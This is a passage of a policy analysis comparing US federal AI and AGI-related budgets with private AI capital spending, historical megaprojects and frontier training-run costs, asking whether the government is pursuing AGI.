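The forecasts for the first four companies come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of the companies' own reports. Microsoft spent less in the quarter than the $50 billion it had forecast, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026). It also cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion because suppliers were late. *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Meta raised the lower end of its range. Oracle's quarterly figure comes from *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (24/7 Wall St., 2026), and its forecast comes from *甲骨文电话会* (龙), a Chinese account of its September earnings call.

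Capex is a loose measure of spending on AI. Amazon's total includes robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*), and its cloud division accounted for only 65% of the July–September figure. About 75% of Microsoft's spending in the quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly processors (陆, 2026, *微软最新财报出炉*). The companies will use many of these processors to run models for customers, not to train new ones.

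The totals also leave out some spending. Meta owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will lease the buildings starting in 2028 and 2029. Those lease payments may never appear as capex. Oracle's total of $90–95 billion overstates its spending, because it expects to pay no more than $70 billion of that in net cash.

The companies are giving up a lot to build all this. Alphabet's capex in the quarter was 121% of the cash its business generated, and it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after capex, fell 70% in a year. If we judge a priority by what a buyer gives up for it, this is much stronger evidence than the Pentagon's request for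 an AI Arsenal of government-owned computers, which would not have required giving up any ships.

Private investment is weak evidence of an aim to build AGI, because data centers have other uses, whether companies or governments build them. Fitzgerald counts how often executives say "superintelligence" on earnings calls, and the latest count for both Amazon and Alphabet is zero. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, talked about demand from cloud customers. Mark Zuckerberg, however, named "personal superintelligence for everyone" as Meta's goal (Meta, 2026).

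### What the AI laboratories spend

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (which SpaceX took over in 2026) rent much of their computing power, so a good part of their spending covers other companies' capital expenditure. When OpenAI pays Oracle for a data center in Texas, Oracle uses the money to recover what it spent on the building and chips. Adding OpenAI's spending to Oracle's capital expenditure would count the same computers twice.

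Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development and the rest on running models for users. The Information reported that OpenAI's total research and development spending, including salaries, reached $6.7 billion in the first half of 2025. According to Bloomberg, xAI used up $7.8 billion in cash in the first nine months of that year, much of it on building its own data centers. In November 2025, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft to train models and serve customers.

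These figures are more than a year old and probably understate current spending by a wide margin, because all three companies have grown quickly since.

### Ratios that answer different questions

| Comparison | Federal, $ billion | Private, $ billion | Federal as share of private |
|---|---|---|---|
| All federal AI research, FY2024, and OpenAI's research compute, 2024 | 3.9 | 5 | 78% |
| All federal AI research, FY2025, and OpenAI's research and development, 2025 at its first-half rate | 4.2 | 13.4 | 31% |
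| Energy Department's request for its AI and quantum office, FY2027, and four companies' capex, 2026 | 1.2 | 730 | 0.2% |
| Pentagon's request for the AI Arsenal, FY2027, and Amazon's capex, 2026 | 46 | 220 | 21% |

The top two rows both cover research spending, but they make the federal share look too large because OpenAI is only one company. If four other laboratories each spent as much as OpenAI did in 2025, the federal share would be about 6%. The government also funds many medical and scientific applications, whereas OpenAI spends most of its research budget on improving its own general-purpose models. The federal share of research that might make AI more general must be smaller still, but nobody has counted it.

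The Energy Department's share is tiny because it requested a few scientific machines, while the companies are supplying computing to much of the world economy. At their July–September rate, the four companies spend $1.2 billion in about 13 hours. Congress's appropriators have rejected even the department's request. The true share is a little higher because some federal supercomputers are funded through accounts that do not mention AI.

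The Pentagon's $46 billion request for the arsenal looks far more serious beside private spending. It equals a fifth of what Amazon expects to spend in 2026, a third of Meta's capital spending or half of Oracle's. But spread over four years, it comes to $11.5 billion a year, or 5% of Amazon's planned spending. Alphabet has already spent more than the arsenal's full cost between July and September, while Congress has not provided any money for the arsenal.

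All federal AI research spending equals 0.6% of the four companies' capex, but this is a poor comparison because a research grant pays for a year of work, while capex buys assets that last for years. Alphabet estimates that a server lasts about six years and a data center between seven and 40. It puts about 65% of its technical spending into servers and networking equipment and 35% into data centers. If all four companies split their spending this way and a data center lasts 20 years on average, every $100 of capex costs them about $11 a year for servers and networking equipment and $2 for data centers. At that rate, $730 billion of capex costs about $92 billion for each year of use.

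Most of that capacity serves customers. If a quarter of it went to AI research, the research computing bought in one year would cost the companies $23 billion annually, before electricity and salaries. Federal AI research spending equals 18% of that, about thirty times the share in the headline. The percentage depends on the quarter, which is a guess, but federal spending looks less negligible when the comparison covers only research.

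### Comparing the machines

Spending is an imperfect measure of computing capacity because chip prices fall and the Pentagon's buildings cost more than Amazon's. Counting chips avoids some of these problems.

| Machines | AI chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Federally supported systems in the NAIRR pilot | 1,360 H100-class GPUs, plus older ones | Running, shared with other users |
| El Capitan, Energy Department | About 44,500 from AMD | Running |
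| Solstice, Energy Department with NVIDIA and Oracle | 100,000 from NVIDIA | Planned |
| AI Arsenal, Pentagon | Perhaps 246,000 for $29.5 billion | Unfunded |
| Colossus, xAI | About 200,000 in 2025 | Running |
| Abilene, Texas, Oracle for OpenAI | About 200,000 delivered from March to August 2026 | Running |

In 2025, Epoch AI compared the world's largest AI computers and found that El Capitan, the most powerful government machine, had 22% of the computing performance of Colossus. Companies owned about 80% of the performance in its dataset, up from 40% in 2019.

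The gap has probably grown. Oracle delivered more than 300,000 GPUs to customers between June and August 2026, more than the Pentagon's $29.5 billion would buy. Of these, 131,000 went to Abilene, where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, which is more than Solstice would contain. Across all sites, Oracle's deliveries matched NAIRR's 1,360 GPUs every ten hours. Jassy said that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds. At that rate, Amazon would match Solstice's number in 16 days, although many of its chips are its own designs and less powerful than NVIDIA's.

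The federal machines are still large in absolute terms. El Capitan's chips can perform about 4.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second at the precision commonly used for training. At 40% efficiency, it could complete 10²⁶ calculations, about five times as many as GPT-4's training run, in 66 days. Its efficiency might be lower because it was designed for nuclear weapons simulations, but even at 20% the run would take less than five months. The government therefore already owns at least one computer that could train a fairly recent frontier model, though it uses that computer for other work.

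### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

Supporters of a national AI effort often compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or the Apollo program, which landed people on the Moon. Both are useful comparisons, but their cost in today's money depends heavily on the conversion method.

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) measures past federal projects as shares of GDP. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP in its peak year, a share equal to about $122 billion today. NASA's budget peaked during Apollo at about 0.8%, or $244 billion today, but that covers all of NASA's work. A 2009 Congressional Research Service study put Apollo alone at about 0.4% at its peak.

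Adjusting for inflation gives much lower sums, because the economy has grown faster than prices. The same study put the total cost of the Manhattan Project at $22 billion and that of Apollo at $98 billion, in 2008 dollars. Prices have risen by roughly half since then, so those totals are about $33 billion and $150 billion in today's dollars.

| | Peak year, as a share of GDP | The same share of GDP today | Total cost, adjusted for inflation |
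|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% | $122 billion a year | About $33 billion |
| Apollo | 0.4% (all of NASA: 0.8%) | $122 billion a year (all of NASA: $244 billion) | About $150 billion |

Adjusted for inflation, the AI Arsenal would cost more than the entire Manhattan Project, and the four companies spent more between July and September 2026 than both projects did from start to finish. The arsenal's $46 billion is 0.15% of GDP, well below either project's peak even if the Pentagon spent it all in one year.

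Spending as a share of GDP is a better measure of priorities than inflation-adjusted dollars because it shows how much of its income a country spent. Inflation-adjusted dollars better indicate what the money could buy, but only roughly, because uranium plants and GPUs have so little in common. Federal AI research in FY2025 was about 0.014% of GDP, and that share would have to grow almost thirtyfold to match the Manhattan Project's peak. The four companies' 2026 capital spending equals about 2.4% of US GDP, three times NASA's peak share, although they are spending some of it abroad.

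### What could a state project train?

Berg and Ho imagine a government project that spends at NASA's peak rate for three years and puts everything into one enormous training run. Their estimate goes as follows:

1. The project spends $244 billion a year, 80% of it on hardware.
2. In the first year, each dollar of hardware buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ calculations a second. This improves by 30% a year, so after three years the project owns chips that can perform about 1.7 × 10²² calculations a second.
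3. Using less precise arithmetic for training doubles that to 3.4 × 10²².
4. Running at 40% efficiency for 100 days, the chips complete about 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations.

They also added up all the NVIDIA hardware the United States was likely to own by the end of 2027, equivalent to about 27 million H100s, which gave 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. They settled on 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, almost 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and about 500 times that of the largest training run known when they wrote.

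Berg and Ho identify several possible obstacles. Such a large buyer would drive up chip prices, a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply, and researchers need time for trial runs before each jump in scale. Their schedule is also out of date because it assumed heavy spending from 2025, which the government did not provide. A three-year project starting in 2027 would finish around the end of 2029.

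Their electricity estimate looks too low. They put the demand at 7.4 gigawatts, somewhat more than New York City's average, and conclude that power would not hold the project back. But they appear to assume that a chip working at 40% of its top speed uses only 40% of its maximum power, and chips in training runs usually draw much more. Without this assumption, the project would need about 18 gigawatts, twice the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity they expected the country to add in 2027. Oracle's deliveries also suggest a higher figure, since it supplied 850 megawatts of capacity for just over 300,000 GPUs, or about 2.8 kilowatts each. A state project could still spread the work over several sites or take power from other users, but electricity would be a serious constraint.

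The companies have already passed Apollo's rate of spending, but as far as anyone outside them knows, none has trained a model with anything close to 2 × 10²⁹ calculations. The chips are split among competing companies, which also use them to serve paying customers. Berg and Ho estimate that bringing the country's AI chips under one organization would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five, without any new construction. The government could concentrate the chips in this way, but at present it would have to get most of them from companies.

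### What does a frontier training run cost?

Companies usually keep the size of their training runs secret, but in December 2026 Anthropic published some information about its own. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training. Anthropic later clarified that this includes reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model that has already learned from text practices tasks and gets feedback (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

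The cost of renting computers for a run of 10²⁶ calculations is fairly easy to estimate:

1. An H100 can perform up to about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At 40% efficiency, it completes 1.4 × 10¹⁸ in an hour.
2. The run therefore takes about 69 million GPU-hours.
3. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million.

Calculating the cost of owning the chips produces a similar estimate. At Berg and Ho's hardware price, a chip that lasts four years and runs at 40% efficiency completes about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ calculations per dollar of its purchase price. The run would use up $90 million of hardware, or about $113 million including other costs. Newer chips and less precise arithmetic could lower the cost, while scarcity could raise it. Oracle said customers renewing GPU contracts this summer paid 20% more than before, even though most of the chips were at least four years old.

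To finish in 100 days, a laboratory would need to buy about 29,000 H100s for $1.3 billion. The gap between $140 million and $1.3 billion explains much of the disagreement about what frontier models cost, though the higher price buys hardware that can be used again for the next model. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov lowered an earlier guess of the compute for some of Anthropic's Opus models from 50,000 H100s' worth to about 25,000 because of Anthropic's new figure.

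Neither price includes the work that comes before the final run. Researchers try out designs on small models, abandon runs that go wrong and train models that the company never releases. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used most of its $5 billion of research compute in 2024 for this kind of work, and only a minority for the final runs of models it released. A rough budget for one model might look like this:

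| Item | Assumption | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 10²⁶ calculations at rental prices | 140 |
| Experiments and failed runs | Four times the final run | 560 |
| Staff | 300 people for a year at $1 million each, including shares | 300 |
| Total | | 1,000 |

The cost of the experiments is the most uncertain. The total is about $700 million if they cost twice as much as the final run, and $1.8 billion if they cost ten times as much. Data, security and safety testing would add more. The $1 billion assumed for a training run in the DARPA and Pentagon comparisons is therefore too high for the final run of a model this size, but reasonable for the whole project.

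The strongest models may cost more. Kaplan's statement covers only most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and Nesov thinks the strongest took more than 10²⁶ calculations. On the same assumptions, a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ calculations would cost about $420 million for the final run and about $2.4 billion in total.

### Are federal sums too small to matter?

Private companies are adding data center capacity so fast that, to keep up, the federal government would have to spend about as much as the Pentagon's entire research budget every year. No committee in Congress has proposed anything close to that. The government is also a small customer. The Pentagon's agreements with four AI companies are worth at most $800 million combined, less than 2% of what Amazon's cloud division sold between July and September.

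Federal AI budgets are large enough to train a single frontier model. If the whole job costs $1 billion, the $4.2 billion for federal AI research in FY2025 would have paid for four. NSF's AI research budget that year would have covered 89% of one, as would the Energy Department's AI budget for FY2026. DARPA's $324 million would have paid for the final training run twice, but not for the experiments and staff as well. NSF would have had to cancel all its AI grants to try this, but neither it nor Congress, which gave it $8.75 billion in total for FY2026, could have said it lacked the money. Kaplan's figure therefore weakens any argument that the government can't be building a frontier model because its AI budgets are too small. A better argument is that agencies have divided the money among thousands of projects with other purposes.

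Staying at the frontier is harder than reaching it once, because the leading companies release several models a year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that training compute and investment can probably keep growing exponentially until the end of the decade. A government that trained a good model in 2027 would have to pay for a new one by 2028 to avoid falling behind.

A federal laboratory would also need efficient training methods. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and not only to more compute. Anthropic believes that it trains models more efficiently than its rivals do, and it keeps most of its methods secret. A federal laboratory with the same chips and only published methods would get a worse model from the same 10²⁶ calculations. If its methods were a third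 as efficient, it would need 3 × 10²⁶ calculations to match Anthropic's model, and it would have to hire people whom the companies already pay extremely well.

The importance of algorithms could also make small federal grants more valuable. NSF and DARPA funded some of the early research on neural networks and reinforcement learning, but researchers with such ideas today would probably need a company's computers to test them at scale.

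## Does any federal money target general intelligence itself?

Federal agencies have enough AI money to pay for a frontier model, but none of the funding described so far has AGI as its stated aim. Congress has written AGI into law only as a subject for the Pentagon to study, and it provided no money. In 2024, a federal commission proposed a crash programme to reach AGI, but Congress has not funded it.

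### Searching the budget documents

The most direct test is to search the documents that explain the budget for "general intelligence", "AGI" and "superintelligence". An agency that wanted money for AGI would normally include it among the AI aims it sets out there, because it uses these documents to make its case to Congress.

NSF uses none of the three terms in the overview of its FY2027 budget request or in the AI chapter, titled "AI and the Future of Intelligence". The National Science and Technology Council also uses none of them in the summary or AI research aims of the NITRD supplement, which explains the $2.8 billion request for FY2026.

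Senate appropriators don't use those terms either when they introduce their FY2027 drafts. The Senate Appropriations Committee would add $92 billion to the Pentagon's regular request, and the eight areas it says would benefit include munitions, drones, shipbuilding and alliances, but not AI. The introduction to the committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* mentions AI once, between quantum science and weather research, as one of several "strategic fields".

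The search found mentions of AGI only in defense authorization bills, which set policy but can't provide money. The FY2026 law created a committee to study AGI. For FY2027, Representative Pat Harrigan offered an amendment to prepare the Pentagon for AGI (Harrigan (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). With Honor (2026), a group that supports veterans in politics, lists two smaller proposals for the Senate's version. One would add China's progress toward AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military. The other would make the Pentagon's AI chief responsible for dealing with threats from AGI.

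| Document | Part searched | Hits | Money attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| NITRD supplement, FY2026 request | Summary and AI research aims | None | – |
| NSF request, FY2027 | Overview and AI chapter | None | – |
| Senate committee statement on defense, FY2027 | Introduction | None | – |
| Senate committee statement on commerce and science, FY2027 | Introduction | None | – |
| Defense authorization law, FY2026 | Section 1535 | "Artificial general intelligence", four times | None |
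| Harrigan's amendment, FY2027 | Whole text | "Artificial general intelligence" and "AGI", throughout | None |
| Senate defense authorization proposals, FY2027 | List of proposals | "Artificial general intelligence", twice | None |

A search like this can miss a passing mention deep in a budget book, and it will miss any aim that officials describe in other words. The closest matches in the agencies' AI plans are DARPA's "collective agentic intelligence" and the Energy Department's self-improving models, but neither refers to AI that can do most intellectual work.

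### Is research on learning and reasoning AGI research?

The National Science and Technology Council lists six aims for federal AI research. The most relevant to general intelligence is to advance "foundational AI capabilities such as perception, representation, learning, planning, and reasoning". The others are to help people work with AI, make it secure and controllable, supply data and places to test AI, set standards, and form partnerships with companies.

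Some of this could reasonably be called AGI research. A system that could perceive, learn, plan and reason well in any field would be most of the way to AGI, and the council does not tie these abilities to medicine, weapons or any other use. Progress in one use can also spread to another; for example, an algorithm that helps a warehouse robot plan its route might help an AI agent plan a month of experiments. Companies that say they are trying to build AGI work on the same abilities.

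But a system can have several of these abilities and still be narrow. A chess program plans and reasons extremely well but can only play chess. An AGI programme would have to combine the separate results into one system, as DARPA's managers tried to do in the 1980s, and the council's six aims do not include this. The council also wants AI that will "enhance human decision making", a more modest goal than AI that could make most decisions itself.

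The council writes that federal research "intentionally complements industry investments". If this means filling gaps, agencies should leave general-purpose models to companies, which already spend heavily on reasoning and planning. But it could also mean making industry's investments more productive, in which case an agency might fund research on reasoning so that American companies reach AGI sooner. The council's overall goal of "U.S. global dominance in AI" fits both readings.

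Gap-filling fits the rest of the list better. Companies have little incentive to pay for shared datasets, common standards or open test sites, because their competitors would benefit too. Public research on reasoning can still help AI companies, whatever the council intended.

The amount is hard to estimate because the council divides its totals by agency, not by aim. The FY2026 request included $1,834.0 million for programmes mainly about AI. If foundational abilities received an equal sixth of that, their share would be $306 million, and a generous half would be $917 million. Some of this probably pays for research that would help somebody build AGI, but calling the whole $2.8 billion AGI research would be misleading.

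### The commission that asked for an AGI programme

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a twelve-member panel that Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China, made the clearest official proposal for funding AGI. The top recommendation in its annual report was that Congress "establish and fund" a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI and acquire it.

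The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies rather than a government laboratory. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. Such an appropriation would have been easy to recognize as an attempt to reach AGI, because the purpose was explicit and the money would have gone to the companies most able to do it. The commission did not propose a sum, but a program with the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would cost about $122 billion a year.

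Congress made no such appropriation. FY2025 is weak evidence, because the government ran on full-year stopgap funding that generally ruled out new projects. FY2026 is better evidence, because legislators had had fourteen months to consider the idea when they finished the main research bills in January 2026. They funded AI at NSF, the Energy Department and the Pentagon, but did not create an AGI programme at any of them.

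A year later, President Trump also used the Manhattan Project comparison, but for the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science, rather than for general intelligence. The Pentagon's $46 billion request for computers is closer to the scale the commission had in mind, but its stated purpose is military computing. Congress has funded neither the request nor the commission's proposal. The commission can only advise, so its proposal is evidence of its members' aims, not those of Congress or the President.

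### The AGI study committee

Congress addressed AGI in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act, which became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to set up a steering committee on AGI by 1 April 2026. The provision stayed in the bill through negotiations between the House and Senate, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025).

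The members are very senior. The Deputy Secretary of Defense leads the committee together with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the second-ranking officers of the military services sit on it, along with the Pentagon's chief financial officer. They have to meet at least once every three months and do the following:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than anything that exists today, including systems that "approach or achieve" AGI;
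- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, including frontier models, AI agents, brain-inspired chips and ideas from cognitive science;
- assess whether adversaries are trying to develop AGI, and plan defenses against its use;
- work out how advanced AI would affect commanders, and how people could override it;
- estimate what money, staff and infrastructure the Pentagon would need.

The law covers adopting AGI, controlling it and defending against it, but the only AGI development efforts it mentions are those of adversaries. It doesn't define AGI, so the committee's members must decide what counts. LawAI, a legal research group, discusses the committee alongside rules on assessing AI models and securing the AI systems the Pentagon buys. That grouping is fair, since the committee's job is mostly oversight and planning.

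Congress attached no money to the committee. Meetings of officials already on the payroll cost little, and a few analysts could do the research. The estimate of future needs could matter more than these costs, because it could lead to a budget request. The Deputy Secretary must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. By then agencies should have drafted most of the FY2028 request, so the FY2029 request would be the first that officials could build around the findings. The committee expires at the end of 2027.

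The committee probably grew out of a bill that Senator Mike Rounds introduced the previous July, *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (Rounds, 2025), which proposed the same deadline. Congress removed AGI from the committee's name but kept it in the committee's duties.

Harrigan's amendment would go further by creating an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" at the Pentagon to run war games, monitor China's progress, and plan how to work with AI companies in a crisis. The amendment defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts in a wide range of fields, including weapons, hacking, research and self-improvement. This definition is close to the usual one but gives more weight to dangerous abilities.

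One clause in the amendment comes closer to building AGI than anything in the FY2026 law. It would have the Pentagon's AI chief assess the value of a "centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to develop AGI or similarly advanced AI. The assessment would cover the project's size, location, staff, chain of command and protection against spies. The AI chief could conclude that the project is a bad idea, and the amendment provides no money for the assessment or the project.

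According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), by mid-October the full House had passed its FY2027 defense authorization and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed its own version. It is unclear whether Harrigan's amendment made it into the House version. Even if it did, the Pentagon would have to pay for the initiative from money it already has or wait for a separate appropriation.

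### "Super intelligence" as a new name for AI

The White House has done the opposite of Congress, changing names while leaving the work mostly the same. In September 2026 it unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Federal agencies must now use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official letters, reports, websites and job titles (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

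Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems beyond AGI. The order applies the term to all AI, including programs that sort invoices. Vincent points out that the change does not mark a technical milestone or alter existing AI regulations.

The Pentagon has renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office. Cameron Stanley, who runs it, said existing programmes, solicitations and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted". The office's flagship is still the Maven Smart System, and the new name does not broaden what that system can do.

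The timing also makes it unlikely that the new name came with new money. The FY2027 request was almost six months old when the White House issued the order, and the Pentagon's current stopgap funding generally follows FY2026 rates. If the FY2028 request included a large increase for the office and described work on general-purpose models, that would be much better evidence of a change in aims.

The office's work has become harder to check. Vincent found that its website now names only Stanley and the principal deputy, and Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who runs Maven. This could be ordinary confusion during a reorganization and is not evidence of a secret AGI project, but outsiders would struggle to notice if the office took on new research.

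The President also announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. The Washington Examiner described it as an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. A task force can borrow staff from other agencies, so it can start without an appropriation. The White House sent Congress the FY2027 request before the Super Intelligence Force existed, so the request could not have included money for it by name.

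The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy coordinates federal research policy and counts AI among its priorities. Its budget is flat at $8.0 million from FY2025 through the FY2027 request, according to the House Science Committee (2026). That would be enough to coordinate an AGI programme but not to run one.

The order will make future word searches much less useful. The White House and its agencies wrote the FY2026 and FY2027 requests before it took effect, so a mention of superintelligence in them would have been informative. In the FY2028 request, the same search could turn up thousands of references to chatbots, drones and tumor scans.

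### What does the government spend on testing frontier models?

Funding for CAISI, the testing center at NIST, is much easier to count as new money than funding for the renamed offices. NIST (2026) lists the center's current budget as $11.0 million and its FY2027 request as $28.0 million, while the House Science Committee puts the request at $27 million.

Other figures for the current budget differ slightly. Federal Budget IQ reports that Congress, in the statement accompanying the FY2026 appropriation, directed at least $55 million to NIST's work on AI, including "up to" $10 million to expand that work through CAISI. IFP, a science and technology policy think tank, puts the center's operating budget at $15 million. NIST may be supplementing the congressional money from its other accounts, but all three figures are tiny compared with the cost of the models CAISI tests.

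The budget also limits the center's staff. If each employee costs $300,000 a year, including benefits and overhead, $11 million would pay for at most about 36 people. The FY2027 request would raise that maximum to 93. The actual number of full-time staff is probably lower, because the budget must also cover computing time and outside experts for testing frontier models.

The administration has made expanding CAISI's testing a priority, even as it proposes shrinking most of NIST. CAISI's budget would rise by $17 million. NIST's total AI funding would rise by the same amount, so its other AI work would stay flat. Funding for NIST's laboratory programmes would fall by 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Congress has not yet approved the increase for CAISI.

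### Building AGI and preparing for it

The government can pay to measure or prepare for AGI without paying to build it or wanting it built. IFP argues that the government needs CAISI to anticipate advances in AI. Someone could accept that argument whether they hope companies will build AGI or dread it.

Spending to prepare for AGI could still serve its purpose if a company built AGI next year. CAISI could test the system and the Pentagon's committee could have a policy ready for it, but a government programme to build AGI first would have failed.

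Testing a model also takes far fewer resources than building one. To find out whether a new model can help someone design a dangerous virus, CAISI needs biologists to write questions, access to the model and enough compute to run it a few thousand times. The company that built the model needed data, researchers and months of training on tens of thousands of chips. Even the requested $28 million is less than 3% of the roughly $1 billion that an entire frontier-model project might cost.

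The distinction is imperfect because good tests can help companies build better models. If CAISI published a hard test of scientific reasoning, companies could use it to find their models' weaknesses and train the next ones to do better. Officials are partly counting on this. The National Science and Technology Council wants agencies to develop benchmarks that "spur AI development and focus industry efforts on critical challenges", and NIST says the larger budget would help CAISI accelerate innovation. But the companies would still pay for the training and decide what to build.

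Preparing for AGI can also be a step towards building it. If the Pentagon studied a secure AGI project and found it worthwhile, the study would probably list the staff and computers the project needed, and officials could turn that list into a budget request. Until they do, money for preparation is good evidence that officials think AGI is possible, but weak evidence that they want the government to build it.

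### The four questions, applied to each budget line

The table below compares the main budget lines. A line is "large enough" if it could cover a frontier-model project costing about $1 billion, ignoring legal limits on what the agency can buy.

The AI Arsenal comes closest to giving the government the means to build AGI, and the Energy Department's proposed office would also buy powerful computers. Neither has AGI as its stated purpose, and Congress hasn't funded either one. The lines that explicitly mention AGI have no funding.

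| Budget line and status | Stated purpose | What it buys | Large enough? | What the government gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH AI research: $1.3 billion, FY2025 estimate | Medical research | Medical applications and data | Yes, but split among many projects | Unclear; some of it is relabeled work |
| NSF AI: $655 million, FY2027 request | AI leadership, science and education | Grants, institutes and training | No, about two-thirds of a project | Deeper cuts to most other fields |
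| NAIRR Operations Center: $35 million over five years, awarded September 2026 | Access to AI tools for researchers | Staff and a portal, with compute from other sources | No | Very little |
| Energy Department AI: $889 million, FY2026 enacted | Science, energy and nuclear weapons | Mostly specialized models, plus some general methods | Almost | Little; other science funding also grew slightly |
| Office of AI and Quantum: $1.2 billion, FY2027 request, rejected by both committees | Genesis Mission | Supercomputers and their running costs | Yes | Old infrastructure money, alongside proposed cuts to other science |
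| Genesis pledge: $5 billion, July 2026, not an appropriation | AI for science | Awards, datasets and facilities | Yes, but split among about 15 agencies | Unclear; may include existing projects |
| DARPA AI: $242 million, FY2026 request | Reliable AI and new methods | Research by small teams | No, only the final training run | Nothing; AI would shrink while electronics grew |
| Autonomous warfare group: $54.6 billion, FY2027 request, mostly unfunded | Drone warfare | Drones, defenses, sites and software | Yes, but mostly for equipment | Very little; 98% is outside the regular budget |
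| AI Arsenal: $46 billion, FY2027 request, unfunded | Military computing | Chips and data centers | Yes | No ships or aircraft |
| Agreements with four AI companies: up to $800 million, 2025 | Military and office prototypes | Adapted versions of existing models | No | Little; OpenAI's first payment was $2 million |
| CHIPS factory grants: $31.7 billion, awarded by July 2026 | Secure chip supply | Factories that companies own | Yes, but companies sell the chips | Arguably the science funding that the same Act authorized |
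| CAISI: $28 million, FY2027 request | Testing and standards | Staff and evaluations | No | Other laboratory work at NIST |
| AGI study committee: no money, FY2026 law | Preparing for AGI | Officials' time | No | Nothing |

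## Could the government be pursuing AGI without it showing in the budget?

Public appropriations show only what the government itself spends openly. A government that wanted AGI could leave companies to build it, help them through tax breaks and other policies that nobody counts as AI spending, or hide its own project in a classified account. In each case, its public AI budgets could look much like the ones Congress has passed.

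### Why pay for what companies are already building?

Private AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). A government that wanted AGI could reason as follows:

1. Several American companies are trying to build AGI and can raise far more money for it than Congress is likely to provide.
2. The government needs an American company to get there before China does, but it doesn't need to own the result.
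3. Once a company succeeds, the government can buy access, and it has legal powers to use if the company refuses.
4. Public money would partly replace investment that companies would have made anyway, so each federal dollar would bring AGI only slightly closer.
5. The government should therefore spend almost nothing on building AGI and concentrate on removing obstacles for companies.

On the third step, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the President might be able to centralize control of AGI development without nationalizing any companies by using the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to accept national defense contracts.

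*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a 2024 forum post, makes the economic part of the argument. It replies to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicted in *IV. The Project*, part of Situational Awareness, that people in Washington would be asking by 2026 or 2027 whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. The post points out that armies depend on electricity, steel and computers, but governments mostly just buy them. The military protects a bomber by keeping the last few steps of production secret, and leaves the power industry alone. One commenter objected that AGI has a bottleneck electricity lacks, because a rival who steals the trained model gets most of what matters. The risk of theft is a good reason for the government to guard the companies, but not to pay for their training runs.

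The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, goes further, calling the government under both Biden and Trump the "chief enabler" of American companies in the race to AGI. It cites investment, executive authority and a choice not to regulate. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, notes that the Pentagon was deeply involved in the internet, microprocessors and GPS from the start but not in modern AI. His account suggests that the government may have come late to AI rather than followed a deliberate plan.

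The fourth step is the weakest. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) argues that private money goes mostly to one family of methods, and that the government should fund alternatives, safety research and data from the physical world. Federal money for these would add to private spending instead of replacing it. A government that wanted AGI would therefore still have useful things to buy, and DARPA's small programmes cover only a few of them. Small budgets are still some evidence against an AGI aim, but much weaker evidence than if companies were not already spending so much.

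Some people who want a national push for AGI complain that there isn't one. A writer for the Alexander Hamilton Society objects that the Genesis Mission has no way to draw on private companies' ability to scale up. *The US must step up its artificial general intelligence game*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, says the country has "let Silicon Valley rule the game". These writers would not know about a secret plan, but they evidently don't see current policy as an unannounced push for AGI.

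### What would give the aim away?

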